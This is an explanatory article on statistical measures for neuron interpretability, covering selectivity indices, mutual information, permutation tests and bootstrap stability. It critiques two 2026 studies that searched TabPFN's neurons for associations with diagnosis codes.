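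The index only works if activations are never negative, so it can't be used on TabPFN's layer outputs, which can be negative. If the two averages are 0.5 and −0.4, for example, the index is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, which is meaningless on a scale from 0 to 1. The index also depends on the baseline. Adding 1 to all of the on/off neuron's activations lowers its index for boats from 0.78 to 0.24 but doesn't change its mutual information. For a unit that is never active, the formula gives 0/0. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) adds 0.0000001 to the denominator so that such a unit scores 0. This constant is far too small to help with units that are active but very weak.

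Amjad and colleagues propose an information-theoretic counterpart, Kullback-Leibler selectivity. For each class y, it measures how far the distribution of the neuron's binned activation T within that class departs from its overall distribution, and it takes the highest result:

KL selectivity = max over y of Σₜ P(t | y) log₂ [P(t | y) / P(t)].

For the on/off neuron, the sum is 2.56 bits for photographs with water and 1.38 bits for photographs with boats. Mutual information is the average of these sums over the classes, weighted by how common each class is, so KL selectivity can't be lower than mutual information. It can be much higher. A neuron that perfectly isolates a class with one image in a thousand has only 0.011 bits of mutual information with that class's label, but its KL selectivity is log₂ 1,000, or almost 10 bits.

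This helps find detectors of rare classes, but it also gives high scores to noise. With ten equal-occupancy bins, if one of the classes contains a single image, *every* neuron gets at least 3.32 bits, which is more than the perfect water detector gets for water.

The difference in mean activation, which gives the direction of a response, is also a simple measure of its size. It is 0.7 for boats and 1 for water. Neurons with a larger range get larger differences, so to compare neurons, we divide each difference by that neuron's standard deviation. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) lists related scores for language models, such as a neuron's mean activation on words with the concept, or its average precision when its activation is used to predict the concept. These scores rank neurons for one concept, so they are closer to saliency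 than to selectivity. They also treat each neuron separately, so they miss what the survey calls group neurons, which represent a concept only in combination.

The table compares the measures for three neurons in a network with ten equally common classes. The first neuron is on for one class, the second for two and the third for five. Each selectivity ratio is for a class that switches the neuron on.

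| Classes that switch the neuron on | Mutual information with the class | Selectivity ratio | Class selectivity index | KL selectivity | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 bits | 0.76 | 1.00 | 3.32 bits | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.72 bits | 0.33 | 0.80 | 2.32 bits | 0.89 |
| 5 | 1.00 bits | 0.10 | 0.38 | 1.00 bits | 0.56 |

Mutual information with the class rises from top to bottom, while all the other measures fall. The neuron that is on for five classes is the least selective but the most informative, because it halves the number of possible classes. Its selectivity ratio is 0.10 for all ten classes, including the five for which it is off.

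Morcos and colleagues found this opposition when they compared image classifiers they had trained with and without batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training. With batch normalisation, the units had lower class selectivity indices but more mutual information with the class. Researchers who reported only one of these measures could conclude that batch normalisation makes units more meaningful or less meaningful, depending on which one they chose.

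### How far the indices disagree

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied several measures to the same units in AlexNet, an early image classifier. They recorded more than 5,000 units on the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. Besides the class selectivity index, they used:

- **Localist selectivity.** A unit passes if every image of one class activates it more than any image of another class. This is the grandmother cell in its strict form.
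- **Precision.** This is the share of the 60 most activating images that belong to the same class. Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if its precision was above 0.75.
- **Recall with perfect precision.** This is the share of a class's images that activate the unit more than any image of another class does.
- **Maximum informedness.** Informedness is recall plus specificity minus 1, where recall is the share of the class's images above a threshold and specificity is the share of other images below it. The measure uses the class and threshold that give the highest value.

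For boats, the on/off neuron has a recall of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, so its informedness is 0.7. (For an on/off neuron this always equals the difference in means.)

No unit in AlexNet passed the localist test. Yet in one layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units sampled had a class selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The highest recall with perfect precision of any unit was 0.08, for one that seemed to detect monarch butterflies. At least one image of something else activated that unit more strongly than 92% of the monarch images did.

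Another apparent monarch detector shows where the disagreement comes from. Its top 60 images included 59 monarchs, a precision of 0.98, and it had a class selectivity index of 0.92 and a maximum informedness of 0.82. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the data, and 72 monarchs didn't activate it at all. At the threshold with the highest informedness, over 99% of the images that passed were not monarchs. Informedness can still be high because monarchs make up only 0.17% of the images. If a tenth of the other images pass the threshold, there are 72,000 false alarms and at most 1,241 hits.

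The measures can even give different answers about which concept a unit detects. Gale and colleagues generated artificial images that strongly activated particular units and asked volunteers what they saw. For one unit, the volunteers saw dogs, and the photograph that activated it most was of a flat-coated retriever, but the unit's preferred class according to the class selectivity index was "monitor".

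Gale and colleagues conclude that precision and the class selectivity index are misleadingly high and that these networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers. The evidence for the first conclusion is strong. The second depends on how strictly we define a detector, and they admit that this is partly a matter of terminology. They also suggest that the second monarch unit responds to an unknown feature that is more frequent in monarchs than in other classes. If so, the unit may be highly selective for a concept that isn't among the 1,000 class labels, just as our neuron is selective for water.

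### Scores that need no labels

When labels are missing, researchers can instead measure whether the inputs that activate a unit resemble each other. A high score would suggest that the unit is monosemantic, meaning that it responds to only one kind of thing, but it wouldn't show what that thing is. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) defines a unit's interpretability index as the average pairwise similarity of the five images that activate it most. The similarity scores usually come from a separate image network that approximates human judgements of how alike two pictures look.

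To validate the similarity measure, they used an earlier experiment in which people saw some images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new images would also activate it strongly. Automatic choices based on image similarity agreed fairly well with the human choices for early layers of ResNet50, with an area under the curve of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. Agreement was weaker for later layers, where abstract concepts are more likely.

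The same index works for directions that combine several neurons. Klindt and colleagues computed it for directions from K-means clustering and from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents a layer's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. In an early layer of ResNet50, the clustering directions scored higher on average than single neurons and slightly higher than the sparse autoencoder's features. The index has arbitrary units, so it is hard to say how much the small difference between clustering and the autoencoder matters.

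Such an index depends on the images and the measure of similarity instead of on a concept list. Because it looks at only five images, it also has the same weakness as precision. The second monarch unit would probably score well, since 59 of its top 60 images were monarchs. If a unit responds equally to lipstick and wild boars, there is a 1 in 16 chance that its top five images all show the same one. If it responds slightly more to lipstick, all five may show lipstick, and the index would miss the boars.

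### Concept cells and the limits of a short list

Neuroscientists face a harder version of this problem because they can record a human neuron only briefly and show only a small number of pictures. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) reported the recordings that made the "Jennifer Aniston" cell famous in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. They showed eight epilepsy patients an average of 89 pictures per session, including several views each of about 14 people, animals, buildings or objects. Of the 993 units they recorded, 132 responded to at least one picture, and these responded to only 2.8% of the pictures on average.

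They then tested whether a unit responded to different views of the same thing. For each unit, they calculated the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random picture of the preferred person activates the unit more than a random other picture does. (Our on/off neuron gets 0.85 for boats, counting ties as half.) They compared this area with the areas for 99 random groups of pictures. Fifty-one units passed, with a median area of 0.94. In *Gnostic cells in the 21st century*, Quian Quiroga calls such neurons concept cells.

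Eight of the 51 units responded to two different people, or to a person and an object. Quian Quiroga and colleagues argued that the other cells probably respond to more things than the pictures revealed, because researchers would be very unlikely to find a cell's only preferred person in half an hour.

A rough calculation supports this argument. Suppose a patient knows 10,000 people, places and things, and each unit responds to exactly one of them. Even if all 89 pictures showed something different, they would activate only about 9 of the 993 units. The pictures actually activated 132, so the average unit would have to respond to about 15 things. The true number could be higher, because many pictures showed the same person. It could be lower, because the researchers had chosen pictures that produced responses in an earlier session, and because 650 of the units were "multi-units", whose signal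 may mix several neurons.

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, analyzed the question probabilistically and found the recordings consistent with a sparse code, in which each neuron responds selectively to a small fraction of stimuli. A sparse code doesn't require grandmother cells, because a small fraction of everything a person knows can still be many things.

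A neuron's preferred concept may also be broader than one person or object. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, recorded 4,917 units in 25 patients who looked at 100 images, ten from each of ten categories. Classifiers trained to recognise the categories from the units' combined activity also worked on images not used in training. This result concerns populations of neurons rather than single cells, but it shows why a set of pictures should contain several members of each category. If the set has only one animal, a cell that responds only to that animal can't be distinguished from one that responds to animals in general.

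The same reasoning gives a rough limit on what a concept list can rule out. Suppose a neuron responds to one of 24 concepts and not at all to the other 23, so its selectivity is a perfect 1. If the 23 were randomly sampled from a larger population of concepts, the neuron could still respond to as many as 12% of that population, because a neuron that does so has a 5% chance of responding to none of the 23 (0.88²³ ≈ 0.05). If the neuron responds to none of 353 concepts sampled this way, the limit falls to 0.8%. Even these limits may be too optimistic, because real lists contain the concepts that somebody thought to label rather than a random sample.

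## Testing saliency and selectivity against chance

A search over 2,304 neurons and 24 concepts covers 55,296 pairs. Even if no neuron were related to any concept, a test with the usual 5% threshold would flag about 2,765 pairs. Both 2026 studies therefore compute a p-value for each pair and correct it for the number of pairs. The p-value is the probability of a score at least as high as the one observed if the neuron and concept are unrelated. The January study computes it with a formula, and the April study does so by shuffling the data.

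### The January formula

Knauer and Rodner derive their p-values from two assumptions. For any one concept, the neurons' mutual information scores are independent draws from the same distribution. For any one neuron, so are its surprisals for the different concepts. The rest takes three steps:

1. If no neuron has an advantage, its rank for a concept is random. In a large network, the share of neurons that score at least as high is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.
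2. Surprisal is −ln of this share, so it exceeds s only if the share is below e⁻ˢ, which has a probability of e⁻ˢ. This is the exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The p-value of a surprisal is thus the share itself.
3. Selectivity is one of C such surprisals divided by their sum. If we cut a stick of length 1 at C − 1 random points, the lengths of the pieces have the same distribution as these ratios. The leftmost piece is longer than s only if all C − 1 cuts land to the right of s, and each does so with probability 1 − s. The p-value is therefore (1 − selectivity)^(C−1), the upper tail of a Beta(1, C − 1) distribution.

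With 24 concepts, a selectivity of 0.25 has a p-value of 0.75²³, or 0.0013. This would be convincing if only one pair were tested, but about 74 of the 55,296 pairs would reach a selectivity of 0.25 by chance.

The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm in the whole search below the threshold. There are N × C pairs with two tests each, so the factor is 2NC, or 110,592. Knauer and Rodner apply it to the smaller of the two p-values:

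p = min(1, 2NC × min(share, (1 − selectivity)^(C−1))).

The surprisal half of this test can never be significant. Even the best neuron for a concept has a share of 1/N, and multiplying that by 2NC gives 2C, or 48 for 24 concepts. A larger network doesn't help because N cancels out. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that ranking reduces statistical power and that selectivity effectively determines significance.

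A neuron can therefore have a significant result without being salient. Suppose a neuron ranks in the middle for boats, with a surprisal of 0.69, and so low for the other 23 concepts that its surprisals for them add up to 0.3. Its selectivity for boats is 0.70 and its corrected p-value is about 10⁻⁷, although half the neurons in the network are more informative about boats.

### Recomputing the reported p-values

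The highest selectivity in the January study is 0.73, in the task of predicting transfer to intensive care. With 24 concepts, the formula gives 110,592 × 0.27²³, or about 9 × 10⁻⁹. The reported value is 2.1 × 10⁻⁶, more than 200 times as large. Two other tasks show the same kind of gap:

| Task | Selectivity | Reported p-value | Formula with 24 concepts | Number of concepts that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
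| Transfer to intensive care | 0.73 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻⁹ | about 20 |
| Hospitalization | 0.62 | 0.0057 | 0.00002 | 18 |
| Death in hospital | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.003 | 16 |

Knauer and Rodner don't report the figures in the last column, which come from arithmetic. Their appendix lists 24 high-level codes for the dataset but doesn't count them separately for each task. Codes that no sampled patient had may have been dropped, which would make sense for the mortality task, with its 512 samples. But the hospitalization task fits fewer concepts than the intensive-care task, even though it has 10,000 samples rather than 2,712.

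A selectivity of 0.53 is more surprising when more concepts share the total. The mortality result is far from significant with 16 concepts, but would easily be significant with 24.

### Why the independence assumptions fail

A neuron's surprisals for different concepts tend to be positively correlated. This is unavoidable when codes are nested, as cardiogenic shock is within shock. High-level codes aren't nested, but their surprisals can still be correlated because patients often have several conditions at once. A neuron can also be informative about nearly every concept, for instance because it tracks how ill a patient is, or about almost none because its activation hardly varies.

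An extreme case shows how much this can matter. Suppose a neuron's surprisals for 19 of 20 concepts are always identical, while its surprisal for the twentieth varies independently. The probability that its selectivity for the twentieth is at least 0.73 is then 1/52, or about 0.02, but the formula gives 0.27¹⁹, or about 10⁻¹¹. About 44 of the 2,304 neurons would reach 0.73 by chance, and all of them would be significant under the test.

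Dependence between neurons is a less serious problem. If each layer passes on most of what it receives, a coordinate in layer 12 may be nearly a copy of the same coordinate in layer 11. The Bonferroni correction is still valid, but it is stricter than necessary because it counts near-copies as separate tests. False alarms will also occur in clusters, so finding the "same" neuron in several layers is not independent confirmation.

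Knauer and Rodner list both problems as limitations. They also note that data is scarce and that the formulas are exact only for infinitely many neurons.

### The April shuffle

In April, Knauer and colleagues replaced the formula with a permutation test, which uses the data themselves to find out what chance can produce. For the boat example, it works like this:

1. Compute the saliency and selectivity of every neuron-concept pair.
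2. Shuffle the rows of the label table and leave the activation table alone. Photograph 1 might get all the labels of photograph 612, photograph 2 those of photograph 35, and so on.
3. Recompute every saliency and selectivity, and record the highest saliency and the highest selectivity in the whole search.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. For each pair, count the shuffles in which the highest saliency was at least as high as the pair's real saliency. The share of such shuffles is its p-value for saliency. Do the same for selectivity.
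6. Combine the two p-values with a Bonferroni correction, which for two tests means doubling the smaller one.

Each photograph's labels move together, so after every shuffle, 80 of the 100 photographs labeled "boat" are still labeled "water", and nested codes stay nested. The activation table doesn't change, so near-copies of a neuron remain near-copies. Shuffling breaks only the link between activations and labels. The shuffled estimates have the same upward bias as the real ones, so the bias needs no separate correction.

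Recording only the highest score from each shuffle corrects for the number of pairs tested. If 55,296 pairs of on/off neurons and labels as common as "boat" were all unrelated, the highest saliency (divided by the label's entropy) would exceed about 0.04 in only 5% of shuffles. The water neuron's saliency of 0.35 for boats is far above that. *PERMUTOOLS* (2024), which describes a software package for such tests, notes that including more variables raises the maximum and so automatically makes the test stricter.

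The maximum method loses less power than Bonferroni when the tests are related. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, tests whether the fuel economy of five cars is related to each of ten other properties, with a significance threshold of 10%. Five cars have 120 possible orderings, so the smallest two-sided p-value his method can give is 1/60. Bonferroni multiplies this by the number of tests to get 1/6, which is above the threshold, so nothing is significant. The maximum method finds two significant properties in the same data. On a larger dataset, it rejects 74 hypotheses, while Holm's method, a refinement of Bonferroni, rejects 53.

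However, using a single maximum means comparing every concept with the same value, even though rare concepts get higher scores by chance when saliency is normalised by the label's entropy. The maximum will then usually come from the rarest concepts, and common concepts have to exceed it. Knauer and colleagues reduced this problem by dropping concepts with a prevalence below 100. Hemerik mentions another solution, which is to convert each score to its own p-value first and then apply the maximum method to the p-values.

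The threshold for selectivity depends on how uneven the chance saliencies are. With 24 unrelated concepts of similar prevalence, it would be roughly 0.19 for saliencies computed from ten bins and 0.65 for on/off neurons. With only two concepts, some neuron would have a selectivity close to 1 in almost every shuffle, so the test could hardly ever detect real selectivity.

### Combining the two p-values

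Doubling the smaller p-value means that one strong result is enough. A pair with p-values of 0.01 for saliency and 0.90 for selectivity gets a combined value of 0.02, although its selectivity is consistent with chance. Requiring neurons to pass on both measures means using the *larger* p-value instead, which needs no doubling. Hemerik gives the same reasoning for tests of equivalence, where a claim counts only if two separate tests both succeed.

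Multiplying p-values together, as in Fisher's method, is safe only if they are independent. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) tests, for each label, whether the highest-scoring neurons for audio and for text overlap more than chance would predict. Because all labels in a task use the same activations, the study does not multiply their p-values. It reports the largest p-value in each task, which is an upper bound for every label even if the p-values are not independent.

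### What the shuffle assumes

The permutation test doesn't assume that activations follow a particular distribution, but it does assume that if neurons and labels are unrelated, every assignment of label rows to activation rows is equally likely. Repeated measurements can violate this assumption. The hospital data contain 353,150 training visits from 182,588 patients, almost two per patient. If somebody with heart failure comes in twice, both the activations and the diagnoses will probably be similar on the two visits. Shuffling visits individually breaks up these similar pairs, so the shuffled data vary less than real unrelated data would, and the p-values are too low.

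Knauer and colleagues analyzed much smaller samples, of 352 to 7,512 visits, so fewer patients appear twice. In the mortality task, half the visits ended in death, and each patient can have only one such visit. The hospitalization sample could include more repeat patients. Keeping one visit per patient would remove the problem.

### How many shuffles

The number of shuffles limits how small a p-value can get. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, recommend the formula

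p = (b + 1) / (w + 1),

where w is the number of shuffles and b is the number that match or beat the real score. The added 1 stands for the real data, which are themselves one of the possible orderings. As *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows, this formula is exact if the shuffles all differ from the original and from one another in the relevant sense. If shuffles can repeat, it is slightly too cautious.

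With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, or 0.002 after the doubling. Even a perfect detector needs at least 39 shuffles to reach a combined p-value of 0.05. The April paper doesn't give the number of shuffles or state whether the count includes the original data, so its smallest p-values are hard to interpret.

Using b/w instead can produce p-values of zero. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes tested separately with 1,000 shuffles each. If no gene has any effect, about 30 will have a p-value of zero, and no multiple-testing correction can remove them, because zero times any number is zero. The maximum method largely avoids this problem because it compares all pairs with the same set of shuffled maxima.

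More shuffles take more computing. The version of TabPFN in the April study has 4,608 neurons across 24 layers. With all 660 codes from the three levels, one pass covers about 3 million neuron-code pairs, so 999 shuffles require about 3 billion estimates.

### Stability under a different sample of inputs

A significant association with boats doesn't guarantee that "boat" would still be the neuron's best label in another sample of 1,000 photographs. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) studies this problem for methods that label a neuron with the concept that has the highest similarity score.

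They first ask how far a score in the sample can be from its value in the whole population. For accuracy, the share of inputs on which an on/off neuron and a label agree, the answer is a standard bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimates for all C concepts are within

r = √( ln(2C/δ) / 2M )

of their true values. For 1,000 photographs, 24 concepts and δ = 0.05, r is 0.059. The chosen concept can then be at most 2r, or 0.117, worse than the best one. Our neuron has an accuracy of 1 for water and 0.89 for boats, a difference of 0.11, so the bound just fails to certify that water is the better label. About 1,140 photographs would be enough. The bound covers the worst case, and in practice water would win with far fewer.

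For other scores, r depends on how common the concept is. For the area under the ROC curve, M is replaced by p(1 − p)M, where p is the share of inputs with the concept. This gives an r of 0.20 for a concept in 10% of the photographs and a useless 0.59 for one in 1%. IoU divides the number of cases where the neuron and concept are both on by the number where at least one is on, so only cases where at least one is on count towards the sample size. Yan and colleagues confirmed in simulations that accuracy converges fastest and that the area under the curve does badly for a concept in one of 1,000 inputs.

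Accuracy can be a poor score even if it converges quickly. A neuron that never switches on has an accuracy of 0.90 for boats, higher than the water neuron's 0.89. The paper gives no bound for mutual information, so these formulas don't apply to saliency or selectivity.

The second part of the paper works with any score. Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing from the old one:

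1. Draw 1,000 photographs at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats.
2. Find the neuron's best concept in this new sample.
3. Do this 100 times and count how often each concept wins.
4. Starting with the most frequent winner, collect concepts until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

The method produces a set of candidate labels instead of one. Yan and colleagues applied it to two ways of labelling neurons in image classifiers. Network dissection compares a neuron's active image regions with labelled regions, and CLIP-Dissect uses a model trained on images and text to find a matching word. The table gives averages over neurons.

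| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network dissection: runs won by the most frequent label | 79% | 91% | 28% |
| Network dissection: labels needed to cover 90% of runs | 2.1 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| CLIP-Dissect: runs won by the most frequent label | 67% | 51% | 54% |
| CLIP-Dissect: labels needed to cover 90% of runs | 3.1 | 5.9 | 5.6 |

The same method can thus be very stable on one network and very unstable on another. For a typical ConvNeXt neuron, the label that network dissection assigns most often appears in fewer than half of the runs, so reporting that label alone would be misleading.

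Yan and colleagues also offer a guarantee that the set contains the right concept, but it is weaker than it looks. It requires that the right concept is on the list and beats every other concept by a fixed margin, which nobody knows in practice. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent trials. They all come from the same original sample, so if that sample is unrepresentative, they can all be wrong together. (The formula for the guarantee also appears in two versions, with the probabilities of error and success swapped. Only the version in the main text gives a useful bound.)

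If "water" isn't on the list, "boat" will win in practically every run. Bootstrapping varies the photographs but not the concepts.

We can bootstrap saliency and selectivity in the same way and report a range for each, or count how often a neuron remains the best one for its concept. Repeated photographs raise the nearest-neighbour estimate because their activations and labels are identical, but we can avoid this by drawing, say, 500 different photographs each time. To measure the best neuron's saliency, we should choose the neuron on one half of the data and measure it on the other, since the highest of 2,304 estimates is probably too high by chance.

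### What a small p-value means

A small p-value shows that a neuron and a concept are probably not independent, but not that their association is strong. As Hemerik stresses, even a tiny association becomes significant with enough data. For an on/off neuron, a test Bonferroni-corrected for 55,296 pairs can detect an association of 0.0023 bits with 7,512 inputs, which is half a percent of the uncertainty about boats. With 352 inputs, the association must be at least 0.049 bits. The hospitalization task could therefore have many more significant neurons than the mortality task even if the network treated the concepts identically in both.

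A small p-value also does not show that the neuron detects the concept. The water neuron's association with boats would have a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁰ in a single test, but the test cannot reveal that water explains the association, however many shuffles it uses.

A neuron's response to a concept may be statistically significant without depending on what the network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis did not correct for the number of regions tested. The paper reproduces the effect in an untrained version of the language model BERT, with random weights. Several components of its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews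 correlated with whether the review was positive, at an uncorrected p-value below 0.05.

A correction for multiple testing would remove those correlations, but the paper warns that an effect can be well above chance and still no larger than in a random network. Random weights still pass on information about the input. If photographs of water contain more blue, an untrained network may have units that respond to blue and so are significantly salient for water. Running the same search on a copy of the network with random weights shows how much of the saliency comes from training. The paper also suggests comparing against random rotations of the activations. This would help with TabPFN, where it is unclear whether single coordinates mean anything. If the best rotated coordinate is as salient and selective as the best original one, the search has found information in the layer but nothing special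 about the neuron.

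## What a search of a whole network found

Both 2026 studies searched TabPFN while it made predictions about visits to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The dataset, MIMIC-IV-ED, covers 2011 to 2019 and describes each visit with 64 features on the patient's history, demographics, vital signs and main complaints. The network had four separate tasks, which were to predict death in hospital, transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, a "critical outcome" (either of those two), and hospitalization.

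The concepts were the diagnoses that the hospital recorded as ICD codes, an international standard. In January, Knauer and Rodner extracted 5,684 low-level codes, 1,239 mid-level codes and 24 high-level codes. A high-level code covers a group of diagnoses, such as congenital malformations. The significant results they report are for the high-level codes.

TabPFN can make such predictions without training on hospital data. It is pretrained on synthetic tables, then receives a set of labelled cases together with a new one and predicts the new case's label in a single pass (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026, *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*). Its input can hold only a limited number of cases, so Knauer and Rodner capped the hospitalization task at 10,000 visits, half of them with a hospital stay. The other three outcomes occurred in at most 7% of visits, so for those tasks they discarded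 most of the visits without the outcome to balance the two classes.

### From 55,296 pairs to one

Each of the 55,296 neuron-concept pairs is a point on a chart of selectivity against saliency. Usually no single pair is highest on both measures, so the search keeps the Pareto front, which is the set of pairs that no other pair dominates. One pair dominates another if it is at least as high on both measures and higher on at least one.

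Suppose the image classifier from the boat example has three other interesting neurons besides the one for water:

| Pair | Saliency | Selectivity | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On/off neuron, water | 1.00 | 0.74 | Yes |
| On/off neuron, boat | 0.35 | 0.26 | No |
| Second neuron, dog | 0.95 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Third neuron, tree | 0.80 | 0.60 | No |
| Fourth neuron, bicycle | 0.40 | 0.92 | Yes |

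The January study chooses one pair from the front by taking the knee point, where a small gain in either measure would mean a large loss in the other. A common way to find this point is to draw a straight line between the ends of the front and take the point farthest above the line. Here, that is the dog pair. Switching to the bicycle pair would raise selectivity by 0.04 but lower saliency by 0.55, and switching to the water pair would raise saliency by 0.05 but lower selectivity by 0.14.

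Apart from ties, only a neuron's most salient concept can be on the front. Selectivity divides all of a neuron's saliencies by the same total, so the concept with the highest saliency also has the highest selectivity. The on/off neuron's pair with "water" therefore dominates its pair with "boat". But if nobody had labelled water, the boat pair would have a selectivity of 1 and no other pair in the table would dominate it, so the wrong label would be on the front.

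### The January results

In the intensive-care task, the search chose neuron 113 in layer 12, the network's last layer, and the code for congenital malformations. This pair had a surprisal of 6.13 and a selectivity of 0.73. Two of the four tasks gave a significant result:

| Task | Visits | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 512 | 0.89 |
| Transfer to intensive care | 2,712 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
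| Critical outcome | 2,948 | 0.05 or more |
| Hospitalization | 10,000 | 0.0057 |

The correction covers the pairs within one task. Multiplying the hospitalization p-value by four to account for the four tasks raises it to 0.023, which is still significant.

The result for critical outcomes is odd because the p-value rose from about two in a million for intensive care to at least 0.05 for critical outcomes, although the two tasks are nearly the same. If both samples are evenly balanced, they contain 1,474 visits with a critical outcome and 1,356 with a transfer to intensive care. Every transfer counts as a critical outcome, so 92% of the positive cases in the larger sample also appear in the smaller one. The negative cases probably overlap much less, since the hospital had far more of them than the study needed. The association with congenital malformations may therefore depend on which visits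 were sampled. Drawing the negative cases again and repeating the search would be an easy way to check.

Neuron 113's surprisal of 6.13 for congenital malformations ranks it fifth among 2,304 neurons, since ln(2,304/5) = 6.13. It placed first overall because of its selectivity, which comes from its very low ranks on the other concepts. Its surprisals for the 23 other concepts total 2.3, so on average about nine in ten neurons were at least as informative about each of them as neuron 113 was.

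A few extreme activations could produce this pattern. Suppose only 10 of the 2,712 visits have the code for congenital malformations, and three of these, perhaps by the same patient, push the neuron far outside its usual range. If the estimator uses equal-width bins, those three visits could fall in one bin and all the others in another. The neuron would then have about 0.009 bits of mutual information with congenital malformations, slightly more than the highest value that chance would produce among 2,304 unrelated neurons with ten well-filled bins. It would have almost no mutual information with common diagnoses and would rank near the bottom for them. A plot of the neuron's activations would show whether this happened.

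So the January study is some evidence that a coordinate of TabPFN can be unusually informative about one group of diagnoses compared with others. It is weak evidence for a "congenital malformation neuron", given the problems with surprisal and with its p-values.

### Beating the sparse probes

Knauer and Rodner compared their search with two sparse probing methods, which use linear classifiers to predict a concept from activations. For each concept, the first method trains one classifier on all the neurons and selects the neuron with the most influence on its predictions, as measured by SHAP values. For each concept, the second method trains a separate classifier on each neuron and selects the neuron whose classifier fits best. In all four tasks, the front from the search dominated the fronts from both probes.

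The search could only match or beat the probes. The probes choose from the same pairs that the search scores, and Knauer and Rodner compare the choices by the same two scores. Since the search keeps every pair that no other pair dominates, a probe can at best choose a pair on the search's front. Choosing 24 pairs at random would also do worse than the search. The comparison therefore shows only that the search finds the highest values of the scores it maximises, not that it finds better neurons.

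The comparison also sets neurons for different concepts against each other. Suppose someone uses a probe to find the best boat neuron in the image classifier and gets the on/off neuron. The dog pair dominates this result on both measures, but it doesn't help someone looking for boats. The search can leave many concepts with no neuron on the front, while the probes return one for each.

A fairer comparison would compare the methods separately for each concept, using a criterion that none of them optimises. For example, one could select neurons using half of the visits and measure how well they identify the diagnosis in the other half. If selectivity is the goal, one could measure it with diagnoses that the search did not include.

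### The April search

In April, Knauer and colleagues searched a version of TabPFN with 4,608 neurons and 24 layers, the same number of layers as the classification model in TabPFN-2.5. Their tool, ConceptTracer, lets a user look up which neurons respond strongly to a concept and compare a neuron's saliency and selectivity across concepts. Both measures need only the two tables, so the approach should also work for other networks.

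Fewer than 1% of the neurons, at most 46, had a significant association. The test corrects for the number of pairs, which makes these associations less likely to be due to chance.

The remaining 99% of neurons may still carry information. The test can miss weak associations, especially in the smallest sample (352 visits), and it can miss a diagnosis that TabPFN spreads over many coordinates. The 1% includes only single coordinates with detectable associations, so it doesn't measure how much of the network has a human interpretation.

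Even a significant neuron can be hard to label. One neuron in the study is salient for both electrolyte disorders (E87) and volume depletion. Dehydration can cause both, so we can't tell from the neuron's scores which of the two it tracks, or whether it tracks something they share.

### Why different concepts came out on top

None of the leading concepts from January reappeared among the leaders in April. At first sight, this looks like a failed replication, but the two searches differ in too many ways for that conclusion:

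| | January | April |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 24 |
| Neurons | 2,304 | 4,608 |
| Visits per task | 512 to 10,000 | 352 to 7,512 |
| Low-level codes | 5,684 | 354 |
| Mid-level codes | 1,239 | 282 |
| High-level codes | 24 | 24 |
| Saliency | Surprisal of the neuron's rank | Normalised mutual information |
| Source of p-values | Formula | Shuffled labels |

The new network alone could explain the change. Its developers trained it separately, so coordinate 113 in the new version has no particular relation to coordinate 113 in the old one. The deeper network may also represent different diagnoses, or the same ones in different combinations of coordinates.

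The new definition of saliency could also explain it, even if the network had stayed the same. Unlike surprisal, normalised mutual information takes account of the size of an association, so a neuron ranked fifth for congenital malformations could easily drop out of the top ranks if TabPFN represents them only weakly.

The filter on rare concepts is a less likely explanation for this code. It removed about 94% of the low-level codes and 77% of the mid-level ones, but the April list still has 24 high-level codes, so congenital malformations were probably still on it. The filter may have had more effect at the lower levels, where rare codes could have ranked first in the search by chance.

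Finding the cause requires changing one thing at a time. The quickest test is to apply the April definition to the January activations. If congenital malformations still rank first, the definition isn't the cause, and the next step is to run the same definition and concept list on both networks.

In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) treats poor transfer between studies as a general problem with interpreting single neurons. Wilam proposes that researchers report the population of inputs, a unit that shows how much the result varies across new draws of inputs, and the outcome of checks that rule out artefacts. Researchers comparing training checkpoints should also report the smallest change they can detect.

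Wilam applied this to MLP units in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, and measured how they respond to Python constructs such as the `for` loop. The procedure generates two sets of prompts with the same core examples but different surrounding code, and uses the difference between their results as the unit of noise. Changing the mix of surrounding code, such as the names and the depth of nesting, moved the results by a median of 2.34 units. Using coarser baselines for a neuron's normal behaviour also changed which neurons were on the list.

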